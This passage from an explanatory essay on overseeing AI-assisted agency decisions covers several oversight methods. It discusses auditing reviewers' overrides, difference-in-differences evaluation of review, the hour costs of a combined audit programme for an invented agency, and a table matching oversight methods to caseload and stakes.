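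Laux also argues that if the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification is meant to pool judgements, it should require a third person, because two are almost always too few. This argument is reasonable for majority votes, but under the existing rule either person can block a false match.

An agency should check its reviewers' overrides the same way it checks the AI's recommendations. It needs to log each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any change, then have investigators re-examine some of the refusals that reviewers overturned and some that they let stand. Suppose reviewers overturn 75% of wrongful refusals in group A but only 50% in group B. An audit of approval rates might show the gap between the groups shrinking, while the log would show that reviewers are still less likely to correct a wrongful refusal in group B.

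The agency could introduce review in one office first to find out whether review itself improves decisions. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the change in that office with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. If wrongful refusals of qualified people in group B fell from 10% to 6% in the office with review, and from 10% to 9% in the others, the estimated effect of review would be a reduction of three percentage points. The comparison assumes that, without review, the offices would have changed by the same amount.

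### Putting the designs together

The invented agency could combine all of this in one year. The audit would take 150 hours, the 200 careful investigations about 1,820, the matched test 95 and the reopened refusals 307, for a total of nearly 2,400 hours. This is less than the 3,333 hours one reviewer would need to read every decision, but more than the 1,373 needed to read every refusal.

Both the combined programme and a reviewer who reads every refusal would overturn about 90 of the 120 wrongful refusals. The reviewer would have the advantage of doing so before the applicants received their letters. But the reviewer would also overturn 640 sound refusals, against 128 in the combined programme, and would have to repeat the work the next year. The combined programme could find the cause of the wrongful refusals and let the agency remove it.

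The programme works only if its results reach someone who can act on them. Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations have to assign oversight to particular people and train them. At the agency, one manager should have the authority to reopen old cases after an audit and to stop the AI.

Other organisations need a different mix, depending on how many decisions they make, how serious a mistake is and whether they know people's groups.

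| Setting | Main check | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred serious decisions a year | Three people judge each case independently | Matched test files, and an audit that pools several years |
| Thousands of decisions, groups known | Frequent aggregate audits | Careful re-review, then reopening the affected cases |
| Thousands of decisions, groups unknown | Matched test files | A voluntary survey of applicants, or group totals from a statistics office |
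| Millions of minor decisions | Continuous aggregate audit | Random re-review and easy appeals |
| Decisions that are hard to undo | Review before the decision, by someone with information the AI lacks | Audits of both the AI and the overrides |

The last row matters whatever the caseload. If the agency wrongly refuses a grant, it can pay the money later with interest, but if it wrongly separates a child from their parents for a year, they cannot get that year back even if a later audit finds the error. The extra cost of checking each case beforehand is much easier to justify for decisions like the second.
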